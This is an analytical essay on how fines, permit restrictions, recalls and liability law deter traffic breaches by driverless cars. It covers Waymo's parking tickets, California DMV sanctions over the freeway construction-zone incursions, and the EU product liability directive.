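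Fines at 85 North Point Street cost Waymo about $43,000 a year. Moving one pick-up point on a map should cost less than that in engineers' time. If Waymo has noticed the pattern, it probably either has no good legal spot nearby or would lose more in fares by moving than it pays in fines. The city could test which explanation is right by raising the fine only at that address. If the cars moved, the old fine was too low. If they stayed, the street probably needs a legal place to stop.

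Ottenheimer also worries that the city now depends on the revenue. That worry seems exaggerated, since Waymo's fines total about $860,000 a year, while the city issued almost $119 million in parking fines in 2024.

Waymo received 83 citations totaling $9,325 in Austin between 2024 and July 2026, according to city records that The Wall Street Journal obtained. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* attributes 64 of them to tow-away zones, 13 to unpaid meters and nine to double parking. These add up to 86, so some citations may list two violations. In *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem*, Dnistran counts 63 for tow-away zones and puts the fleet at roughly 200 cars. Waymo had paid $7,433 by mid-July, and two cases were dismissed after a plea bargain.

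The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* takes the 64 tickets as a sign of one bug across the fleet. That is plausible, but the totals suggest that local conditions matter too. Austin's fleet has received fewer than one ticket per car in about two years, while San Francisco's receives six per car each year. The cars presumably drive much the same way in both cities, so Austin must have easier kerbs, fewer parking officers or both. The Austin fines are also too small to cover the cost of a software fix. All 64 tow-away tickets together cost roughly what a software engineer earns in a week or two.

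Electrek quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman as saying that the money for a ticket "is nothing to Waymo". In Becker's theory, the company's wealth doesn't matter, because even a very rich company should spend $50 to save $115. But Koopman may be right in practice, since small bills rarely reach the people who decide what engineers work on.

### Can a fine become a price?

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested what happens when a small fine replaces an unwritten expectation. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, but the contract did not mention a penalty for lateness. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, roughly the price of half an hour of babysitting. The other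 four centres continued without a fine.

Before the fine, the six centres averaged eight late pick-ups each per week. With the fine, they averaged 16. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and over the next four weeks the average was 19. At the four centres without a fine, the average gradually fell from ten to eight.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as exclude the child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they did not forget this when the fine ended. A common alternative explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher late, but with the fine they felt they were paying for a service.

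The information effect could apply to a robotaxi company's parking policy, though guilt has little to do with it. A company that is unsure how a city will react to blocked bus stops may be careful. After 8,000 tickets and nothing worse, it knows what blocking a bus stop costs and can budget for it. The study cannot show that this happened to Waymo, because San Francisco has had parking fines all along and nobody has seen how Waymo's cars would park without them.

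The fine was tiny, however, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large one might have kept every parent on time. A French city later charged late parents according to the length of the delay and their income, with exclusion as a last resort, and did not see the same rise in lateness.

Becker treats any punishment as a price, whether in dollars or in months of jail, so he would not consider it a failure for a fine to act as one. He retells a newspaper cartoon in which a police car carries a sign with the speed limit, a fine of $5 for each mile over it and an invitation to choose a speed you can afford. If $5 covers the harm, his theory gives no reason to object to a driver who pays it. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) acknowledge in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that some economists think gains from harmful acts should not count at all. The authority would then want to stop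 more breaches, perhaps all of them, and the fine would have to exceed *h*/*p*.

Both views seem right for different rules. A robotaxi that stops for 30 seconds in an empty bus stand to let out a passenger with a suitcase may do more good than harm, and a price that covers the delay to buses is a sensible way to ration the space. But nobody wants companies to buy the right to block an ambulance. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a city supervisor wants fines for that. A flat fine alone would be risky there. A fine would work better if it rose sharply with each repeat offense and the company knew it could also lose its permit.

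### When the penalty is too high

A fine above *h*/*p* makes a company spend more on avoiding breaches than the harm to others justifies. A self-driving car might then wait too long at junctions, brake for shadows or stop in the road whenever its software is unsure.

How fines compare with each other matters as much as how large they are. Suppose a driverless car is stuck behind a broken-down lorry, and the authority charges $25,000 for crossing the solid line but nothing for blocking the lane. The company will tell its cars to wait. If 40 drivers then lose ten minutes each and value their time at $20 an hour, the wait costs them $133, while a careful crossing might cause only a few dollars of expected harm. Offenders often choose between harmful acts, so the more harmful act should carry the larger penalty, a principle Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence.

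Timid cars might also get hit from behind more often. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance. That is a reduction of 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars therefore have fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers, but caution may be one reason why the reduction is smaller than at intersections. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front, whereas the two were equally common for human drivers.

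A more serious worry is that high penalties could slow the spread of cars that crash less than people do. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. The rates for crashes with any injury are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. At these rates, if penalties kept Waymo from driving 10 million miles and average human drivers drove them instead, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. The number would be smaller if some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

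Waymo chose the method behind these figures, but other evidence supports them. Jang reports that Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo than for human drivers in the same areas and years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of the latest cars, so modern brakes and sensors on ordinary cars explain little of the gap.

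Critics mostly question the size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. Many human crashes never reach the police, and Waymo adjusts for this only in the any-injury comparison. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. At the national rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

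Jang adds that about half of driverless cars in crashes are empty. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so its crashes look milder for a reason unrelated to how well it drives. In Jang's data, this accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure somebody. Empty cars also add miles without carrying passengers, so a comparison per passenger trip would be less favourable to Waymo than one per mile.

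Even after these corrections, the cars are probably a good deal safer than average human drivers where they operate. That is a reason not to set penalties higher than the harm a breach causes, but it doesn't excuse breaches such as blocking an ambulance, which can do harm that crash rates don't measure.

Defenders of robotaxis can still object that human drivers pay far less than the harm they do. If police catch human drivers once in every 1,000 times they run a red light, a $486 fine costs them an average of 49 cents each time, compared with $500 of harm. Charging only robotaxis for the full harm would push some passengers towards human drivers, who are more dangerous.

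A correct fine would give passengers only a slight push back to human drivers. If a fleet of Waymo's size committed nine red-light breaches a day, at $500 each, the fines would come to about $1 per car per day, or 5 cents a trip if each car makes 20 trips. But an authority that catches one breach in 50 might set the fine at $25,000, then gain access to the logs, start catching 90 per cent and forget to lower the fine. The same nine breaches would then cost about $45 per car per day, or $2.25 a trip, which is enough to send some passengers back to human drivers.

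## Warnings, restrictions and suspended permits

A company that is fined can keep breaking the rule as long as it pays. To stop the breaches, an authority can instead limit what the cars may do by restricting, suspending or revoking the company's operating permit.

Suspending a fleet's permit resembles suspending a driver's licence, but it stops every car, including those that broke no rules. Suspending human drivers for someone else's violation would be unjust, but stopping the whole fleet makes sense because its cars run the same software and so share its faults.

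The two sanctions also end differently. A Californian with four points loses their licence for six months, however much their driving improves, while a permit restriction has no fixed term. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for deploying driverless cars, the department must lift a restriction once the company convinces the department that the problem is gone. Every day of delay costs the company money, so it has a reason to repair the fault quickly, but also to announce the repair before it is sure the fault is fixed.

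### A ladder of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite expect most cases to end near the base, because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

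A regulator whose only penalty is revoking a permit has less power than it appears to, because companies may doubt that it would go that far. Suppose a company has been warned about a fault that would cost $5 million to fix. Losing its permit would cost $1 billion, but the company thinks the chance of that is only one in 1,000. Its expected loss is $1 million, so it ignores the warning. Now suppose the regulator can also ban the company's cars from freeways, which would cost the company $20 million. If the company thinks the chance of a ban is 50%, its expected loss from the ban alone is $10 million, so it fixes the fault.

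Until April 2026, California was in the weaker position because the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had ever done so to only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars kept blocking roads in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary cut in the company's fleet.

The pyramid fits driverless cars imperfectly, because the regulator's response depends mainly on a company's attitude. Braithwaite later matched its levels to different kinds of offender: persuasion for those who want to comply, deterrence for those who calculate whether complying is worthwhile, and incapacitation for those who cannot comply. A robotaxi company may want to comply while its software cannot. Cooperation is a good reason to reduce a fine, but it does not protect a road worker in a closed lane. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black also argue that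 escalating one step at a time can be too slow when the possible harm is severe.

### What follows a notice in California

California's lowest formal rung is the notice of noncompliance, which works as follows:

1. An officer who sees an apparent breach of state or local traffic law records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate, and confirms that the automated driving system was on.
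2. The manufacturer passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous, the limit is 24 hours.
3. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must put right.
4. If the company can't correct the problem, or keeps breaking the rules, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

If an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, the officer must send copies to both the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours, so the DMV does not depend on the company to hand it over.

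The California DMV's most useful power comes at the third step, when it can require the company to identify every incident of the same type, give the software version and describe what it has done to prevent a recurrence. It can also shorten the deadline for a response if it suspects an imminent hazard, and it gives running a red light as an example. One officer's observation can therefore lead to a search of the whole fleet's records, which a ticket to a human driver could not do.

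The notice carries no fine. The California State Assembly noted that the rules specify no penalty and do not make clear what the California DMV will do. Jonathan Groveman, the DMV's spokesman, said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that "repeated noncompliance" could lead to action against the permit, but gave no number. The DMV has been much more definite about deadlines, and has told companies that they can lose their permit just for submitting a notice late.

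There seems to be no public count of the notices issued since July, and the rule that created them does not require the DMV to publish one. Without a count, a company cannot tell how close it is to the next sanction, and outsiders cannot check whether the DMV treats companies alike. A monthly table of notices by company and type of breach would cost little and would make each notice matter more, because cities and passengers could compare the companies.

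Companies have accepted the new rules calmly. In California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the head of the industry's trade association welcomed a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment. Waymo said only that it was reviewing the rules and appreciated the chance to contribute, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). The response was mild partly because the same package opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks, and also because the notices carry no fine.

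### Restricting part of a permit

The April rules gave the DMV intermediate sanctions it had lacked. It can cut the number of cars in an area, bar them from driving on certain roads or in certain weather, shorten their hours, or require a person in each car.

A targeted restriction is better than a general one. Suppose a company's cars commit breaches in closed freeway lanes, and freeway trips make up 5 per cent of its service. Halving the fleet, as Cruise did in 2023, would prevent half of those breaches but remove half of all trips. A freeway ban would prevent all of them and remove at most 5 per cent of trips. But the DMV can only target a restriction if it knows where the fault occurs. A car that sometimes fails to see pedestrians could do so on any type of road, so banning it from some types would not make it safe on the others.

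The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. If the company asks for a hearing within ten days, the DMV must hold it before the order takes effect. The DMV can act immediately in certain cases, including when a company has misrepresented safety information or its cars pose an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force until then.

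The DMV's director, or an employee whom the director appoints, decides the case, so the department judges its own orders. That is a weakness when an order could cost a company millions of dollars. But a dangerous car can hurt someone during a 30-day notice period, so it seems right for the restriction to take effect before the hearing. An outside hearing officer would make the procedure fairer without slowing it down.

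### Seven months of closed freeway lanes

The DMV first used its new powers prominently in November 2026, when it issued an order against Waymo over events that began in Arizona in April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's internal safety committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned about closures.

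On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which a passenger described a car that "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from police. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the weighting was at fault, the software ranked "stay out of closed lanes" too low, which is a version of the ranking problem in the case of the stopped lorry.

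The safety committee met on 19 May and again restricted freeway driving. The company paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. It decided on 8 June to issue a recall and reported it to NHTSA on 12 June. The recall covered all 3,871 driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo described both the restriction and the recall as voluntary, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

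Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed new software in every affected car. The update made the cars better at recognising freeway construction zones, ranked those zones above other hazards and slowed the cars if they might be in one. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more help from remote assistants.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. It announced the return of its freeway service only at the end of July, starting in Phoenix, so the earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

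In early November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the two events to 5 and 6 November, while Maxwell dates the second to 10 November. In either case, the DMV acted within about a week.

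The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway, but does not affect its service on ordinary streets. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), Groveman said the "recurring incursions" endangered construction workers. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they will meet, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

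Waymo also stopped its freeway service outside California. It had allowed freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The order covered the two California areas, and Waymo chose to stop in the other three. In the same month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet for another software update. The DMV has given no timetable for the cars' return to freeways.

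### What each step achieved

The pauses worked completely while they lasted, but the repairs are harder to judge. The incursions in the Bay Area came less than a month after the changes in Phoenix. After the recall, freeway service ran for about 14 weeks before the incursion near Burlingame. Seven cars were involved in May and three in November, but nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars met in either period, so the rate of incursions per closure could have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

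The DMV's word for the events, "recurring", seems more accurate than Waymo's "largely isolated incidents", as reported by Potter. The incursions that Waymo and the DMV have described in detail involved 16 cars on only four dates. On three of those dates, several cars made the same mistake, as they would if the whole fleet had the same fault.

The causes also differed. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on the ramps, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones on the freeway itself. A company can therefore fix the fault behind each incident and still break the same rule again. Before lifting a restriction, an authority needs evidence that the cars stay out of closed lanes in general, not just that the company has fixed the last fault.

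That evidence is hard to collect during a ban. Waymo continues to test on freeways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car, Paoletto reports. But if the full fleet would need 150 days to prove a low breach rate at closures, a test fleet a tenth of the size would need more than four years. The DMV will probably have to accept staged closures and simulations for most of the proof, then reopen freeways gradually, perhaps starting with a few cars or with hours when few crews are at work.

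California's rules give the DMV little guidance on how much proof to demand before it lifts a restriction. The company must submit data showing how it has addressed the problem, but the DMV sets no minimum, whereas a company adding a new type of road to its permit must first complete at least 25,000 test miles. Miles would be a poor measure here, since a car can drive 25,000 freeway miles at midday and meet hardly any closures. A better test would require the car to handle a set number of closures with different layouts of signs and cones.

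The November order probably costs Waymo much more than San Francisco's parking tickets. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week across all its markets. If the freeway pause cuts those trips by 5 per cent, at $20 each, Waymo loses $500,000 a week. Two weeks of losses would exceed the $957,008 in parking tickets that Waymo received in more than 18 months. The people who run the business also notice the order, because longer trips and lost passengers show up in the figures they watch.

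Passengers bear part of the cost too, in slower journeys. A fine avoids this unless the company raises its fares.

The notice of noncompliance appears to have contributed little to this case. The DMV based its public explanation on the incidents themselves, and many people had already seen the video from Interstate 280. Notices should matter more for the illegal turns and ignored stop signs that nobody films, but that will depend on whether the DMV looks for patterns in the notices.

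### Recalling a software version

A recall is the federal counterpart to a permit restriction, but it applies to a product instead of a company's right to operate. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, federal law requires it to tell NHTSA and repair the defect free of charge. A recall is called "voluntary" only because the company acted before NHTSA ordered it to.

For driverless cars, the defective product is a version of the software. Waymo's June recall covered the cars that ran its fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect, including those that had never driven near a cone. When a carmaker recalls a badly made part, it often expects to find the fault in only a fraction of the cars.

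A recall therefore targets only the faulty version and puts a description of the fault on the public record. After Waymo's report, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. The company must also send the California DMV a copy of its defect report on the day of filing.

However, recalls have become a much weaker penalty. A carmaker that recalls a million cars for a mechanical repair pays garages to fix each one, so the cost rises with the size of the fleet. A software company writes the repair once and can send it to 4,000 cars for about the same price as 40. The June recall was costly mainly because the cars stayed off freeways in the meantime. If a company can update its cars while they keep working, a recall involves engineers' time, paperwork and some embarrassment.

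NHTSA also doesn't normally test a repair before the company installs it, though it can investigate later if the fault returns. As the November incursion shows, a fleet can still enter closed lanes after every car has received the recall repair on schedule. The completion rate is a useful measure for airbag recalls, where a new part replaces a dangerous one, but it is weak evidence that new software drives correctly.

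A California rule that links permits to recalls may discourage companies from reporting defects. The DMV can immediately suspend the permit for any vehicles under an open recall of their driving system. This power would be valuable if a company admitted a dangerous fault and kept driving. But a recall report gives the DMV grounds for suspension the same day, so a company that is unsure whether to call a problem a defect has another reason to decide that it isn't one. The DMV could weaken this incentive by announcing that it won't use the power against a company that reports promptly and keeps its cars away from the danger until the repair is ready, as Waymo did in June.

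A recall of three Pony.ai vehicles shows how the system can work at its best. After one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, NHTSA traced the crash to rounding errors that caused the software to register a false loss of position and shut down. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds. NHTSA accepted the company's correction to the code. The DMV was more cautious and, according to the California State Assembly, let Pony.ai return by late 2022 only with a safety driver in each car, which guarded against faults that nobody had found yet.

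### A warning about emergency scenes

NHTSA has also used the lowest level of the pyramid. On 8 July 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

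The letter called such failures a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". This wording suggests that NHTSA might treat the behaviour as a safety defect, which could lead to a recall. The letter threatened enforcement against developers that did not address significant safety concerns, but as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* noted, it specified no penalties. NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions, but the letter set no deadline for the cars to behave differently.

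On the day of the letter, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a recall of 105 driving systems. NHTSA (2026) explained that the software might fail to detect heavy smoke and drive into an emergency scene. The report came too soon to be a response to the letter, although Zoox may have known of the agency's concerns beforehand. Four months later, a Waymo tried to get past the highway patrol on Interstate 280. The letter therefore did not end the problem, and we can't tell whether it reduced such incidents without a count from before and after July.

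After a letter like this, a company can't claim that it did not know its cars had a problem, and a regulator can justify moving to a harsher sanction sooner. There is still fair reason to suspect that the letter may be just a way to look firm. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* presented it alongside the agency's work to cut "red tape" for the same companies. The warning's value depends on whether NHTSA follows it up. A good follow-up would set a number, for instance a maximum rate of blocked emergency vehicles per million miles, and a date by which every company has to meet it.

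### Points for software

California could define its phrase "repeated noncompliance" by giving driverless fleets licence points. Each confirmed breach would add points, and fixed totals would trigger a warning, then a restriction, then a suspension. Companies would know what to expect, and officials would find it harder to be lenient with a popular service.

The threshold for suspending a permit is hard to set. If the human limit of four points in a year applied to Waymo's entire Bay Area fleet of about 1,200 cars, the company would lose its permit after four one-point breaches, or one for every 300 cars. Even an excellent fleet would reach that limit. Scaling the limit by distance makes it far too generous. For a person who drives 12,000 miles a year, four points is one per 3,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been allowed 5,100 points from April through June 2026, when its cars drove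 15.3 million miles in the Bay Area.

Both results are absurd because the human limit exists to catch the worst drivers, whereas a fleet should have to match good ones. If careful drivers received, say, one point every 100,000 miles, Waymo's allowance for those three months would be 153 points. Chance has little effect on a total that large, so a fleet that drove as well as careful drivers would rarely receive more than 190 points, if its breaches were independent.

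Small fleets are harder to judge. A start-up with a fiftieth of the miles would have an allowance of about three points. If the authority acted at six, a start-up that met the standard would reach six by chance in about 9 per cent of quarters, and one that was twice as bad would stay below six in about 43 per cent. For small companies, investigating each breach would work better than adding them up.

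A points system also has to specify whether points attach to a software version or to the company. If they attach to a version, the company can erase them by releasing an update, even one that doesn't fix the fault. If they stay with the company for a fixed period, it remains penalised for faults it has already repaired. A reasonable compromise is to attach points to the company but let them lapse early if an independent test shows that the type of breach has stopped.

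Points based only on police notices would punish companies that work in heavily policed areas and miss nearly all other violations. Points based on audited logs would be fairer, but they require random checks, which California does not yet have.

The points system would also need to record the type of breach. A fleet that collects too many points for blocking bus stops should lose access to those kerbs, not to the whole city. No points system should delay an emergency order. Three cars in a construction zone may add only three points to a total of 153, but they are a good reason to ban that software from the freeway the same night.

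### A service that people depend on

Some critics doubt that regulators will impose the harshest sanctions, such as suspending a permit, once a city relies on robotaxis. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. If the DMV suspended the company, those passengers would be stranded, the drivers it displaced might no longer be available, and politicians would get the complaints.

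Suspending the service would also make roads less safe. At the crash rates Waymo reports, replacing three months of its Bay Area driving with average human drivers would lead to up to about 47 more injury crashes. A regulator could reasonably hesitate to suspend the whole service over a fault at construction sites.

California's record partly supports the critics. The DMV quickly stopped Pony.ai, which had only a test programme, but negotiated with Cruise, which carried passengers, until a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In November it acted against Waymo within about a week, which suggests that size does not protect a company from every sanction. But it chose a restriction that left most of Waymo's service running, and it is still unclear whether it would completely suspend a company of that size.

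The DMV may never need to shut down the whole service if its partial restrictions are strong enough. Requiring a person in every car would keep the service running, but for 1,200 cars working 20 hours a day, at $30 an hour, it would cost the company $720,000 a day in wages. The company could not hire and train that many people overnight, so the DMV would have to phase in the requirement or accept a smaller fleet at first. The people in the cars would also find it hard to stay alert, as the safety driver in Tempe did. Even so, this threat is more believable than a full shutdown, and it gives the company a strong reason to prove that the car no longer needs help.

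Competition would also help, because if several companies served a city, passengers could switch when one lost its permit. In June 2026, the California State Assembly described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, so for now the DMV has no substitute to rely on. More companies would not be enough if they all licensed the same software, because a fault that justified suspending one would justify suspending the others. A regulator that wants to keep suspension a realistic option therefore has to consider, before any system fails, how many different driving systems a city uses.

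## Liability for harm, and insurance

Someone injured by a driverless car needs damages, since fines and suspended permits do not compensate them. But damages are not enough on their own, because most breaches hurt nobody. If one red-light breach in 10,000 causes a crash, as in the earlier example, damages alone would not address the other 9,999. Harm can also occur without an obvious breach. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was driving below the speed limit, and she was crossing outside a crosswalk.

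A company that pays both penalties and damages can pay twice for the same harm. Suppose each red-light breach causes $500 of expected harm, and injured people recover 60 per cent of their losses in court. Lawsuits then cost the company $300 per breach on average, so fines need to add only $200. Regulators rarely know the real percentage, but it is probably well below 100, since many people with minor injuries never sue.

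### What a broken traffic rule proves in court

To win a negligence case, an injured person normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is much easier if the defendant broke a traffic rule. Most American states follow the doctrine of negligence per se, under which an unexcused breach of a safety law is proof of carelessness. The law must aim to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim, and the breach must have caused the harm. A robotaxi that runs a red light and hits a cyclist in the junction meets all these conditions. If the car had a green light but its registration had expired, the lapse would not prove carelessness in the crash.

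Other courts give a breach less weight. In California, a breach creates a presumption of carelessness, which defendants can overcome by showing that they did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. English courts may treat a breach of the Highway Code as evidence of liability, but the breach does not decide the case.

Courts also accept excuses. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit two people who were walking along a New York highway on the side that the law prohibited. They had chosen that side because the other had far more traffic, and the court held that they were not negligent. A company could make a similar argument if its driverless car carefully crossed a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. Sudden illness, which can excuse a human driver, has no equivalent in software. An emergency might still be an excuse, but a company will find it harder to call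 a situation unexpected if its engineers had years to prepare for it.

The doctrine applies to driverless cars only if the law defines who counts as the driver. In Texas, the owner of the driving system is legally the operator, so a court can attribute the breach to that owner. Where the law doesn't define this, the injured person may have to argue that a car that runs red lights is a defective product, and such cases are usually more expensive.

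A driver can obey every traffic rule and still be careless. Driving at the speed limit in thick fog may be negligent, so a company cannot defend itself just by producing a log with no breaches.

### Defects, careless computers and strict liability

In a product liability case over a self-driving car, the injured person has to show that the car was defective. For a design defect, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Experts may have to examine the driving software's code, its training data and the company's tests to answer that. This can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a lawsuit may be worthwhile after a death but not after an injury like a broken wrist.

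Juries can award very large damages in such cases. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, drove past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to find a dropped phone, with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and assigned 67 per cent of the blame to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the entire verdict.

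Punitive damages exist to punish and deter, so more than 80 per cent of the $243 million was in effect a sanction. That portion was also far larger than any fine in the Cruise case. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed its software many times by then. The case also depended on data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it.

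William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman, the safety researcher quoted earlier on Waymo's parking tickets, propose a simpler test. A court would ask whether a human who drove as the car did would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would pay. A video of the car running a red light could be enough, and nobody would have to examine the code. Injured people could still bring a product liability case when they had the evidence for one.

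In 2018, Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued General Motors in San Francisco after a collision with one of Cruise's test cars, claiming that the car itself had driven negligently. GM accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied that it had failed to do so. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on whether a car itself can be negligent.

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its car causes, however well the car drove. German law already makes a car's keeper strictly liable for injuries, up to €10 million per accident when an automated system was driving, twice the normal limit. In the United States, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed that manufacturers take responsibility for injuries from highly automated cars. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* explains that they favor a single federal scheme because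 a car has the same safety features and risks in every state.

The three designs give different answers in ordinary crashes:

| Crash | Product liability | Negligence of the computer driver | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs a red light and hits a cyclist | Company pays if the cyclist proves a defect | Company pays | Company pays |
| Careful car hits a child who runs into the road | Company pays only if a better design would have avoided the crash | Company does not pay | Company pays |
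| Human driver hits the back of a properly stopped car | Company does not pay | Company does not pay | Company pays unless the law allows a defence based on the driver's fault |

Widen and Koopman's test seems the best of these for everyday claims, because it lets a person with a modest injury use the same evidence as after any other crash. Its weakness is that it compares the car with a human driver. A car with sensors on every side might avoid hitting a child when no human could, but the test gives the carmaker no reason to develop that ability.

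### The European directive

The European Union has kept product liability but made defects easier to prove. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original date of 9 December.) Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985.

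The new directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A recital in the original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, lists AI systems as an example of software. If a developer sells defective driving software to a carmaker, both are liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. A company that builds robotaxis only for its own fleet also counts as a manufacturer, so it can be liable even if it never sells a car.

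The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after the person has presented a plausible claim
- the product did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that happened
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use

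A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the person shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A traffic breach may not trigger the presumption about safety requirements, because traffic rules are addressed to drivers and safety requirements to products. For some systems, though, the two overlap. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. Suppose such a system drives at 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone and hits the car in front. The other driver could argue that the system broke a product safety requirement and that the car should therefore be presumed defective. The manufacturer might reply that the crash would also have happened at 80 km/h. If courts accept the other driver's argument, Europe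 will have something close to negligence per se for machines.

The directive also covers software updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a company would be admitting to a defect every time it fixed a fault.

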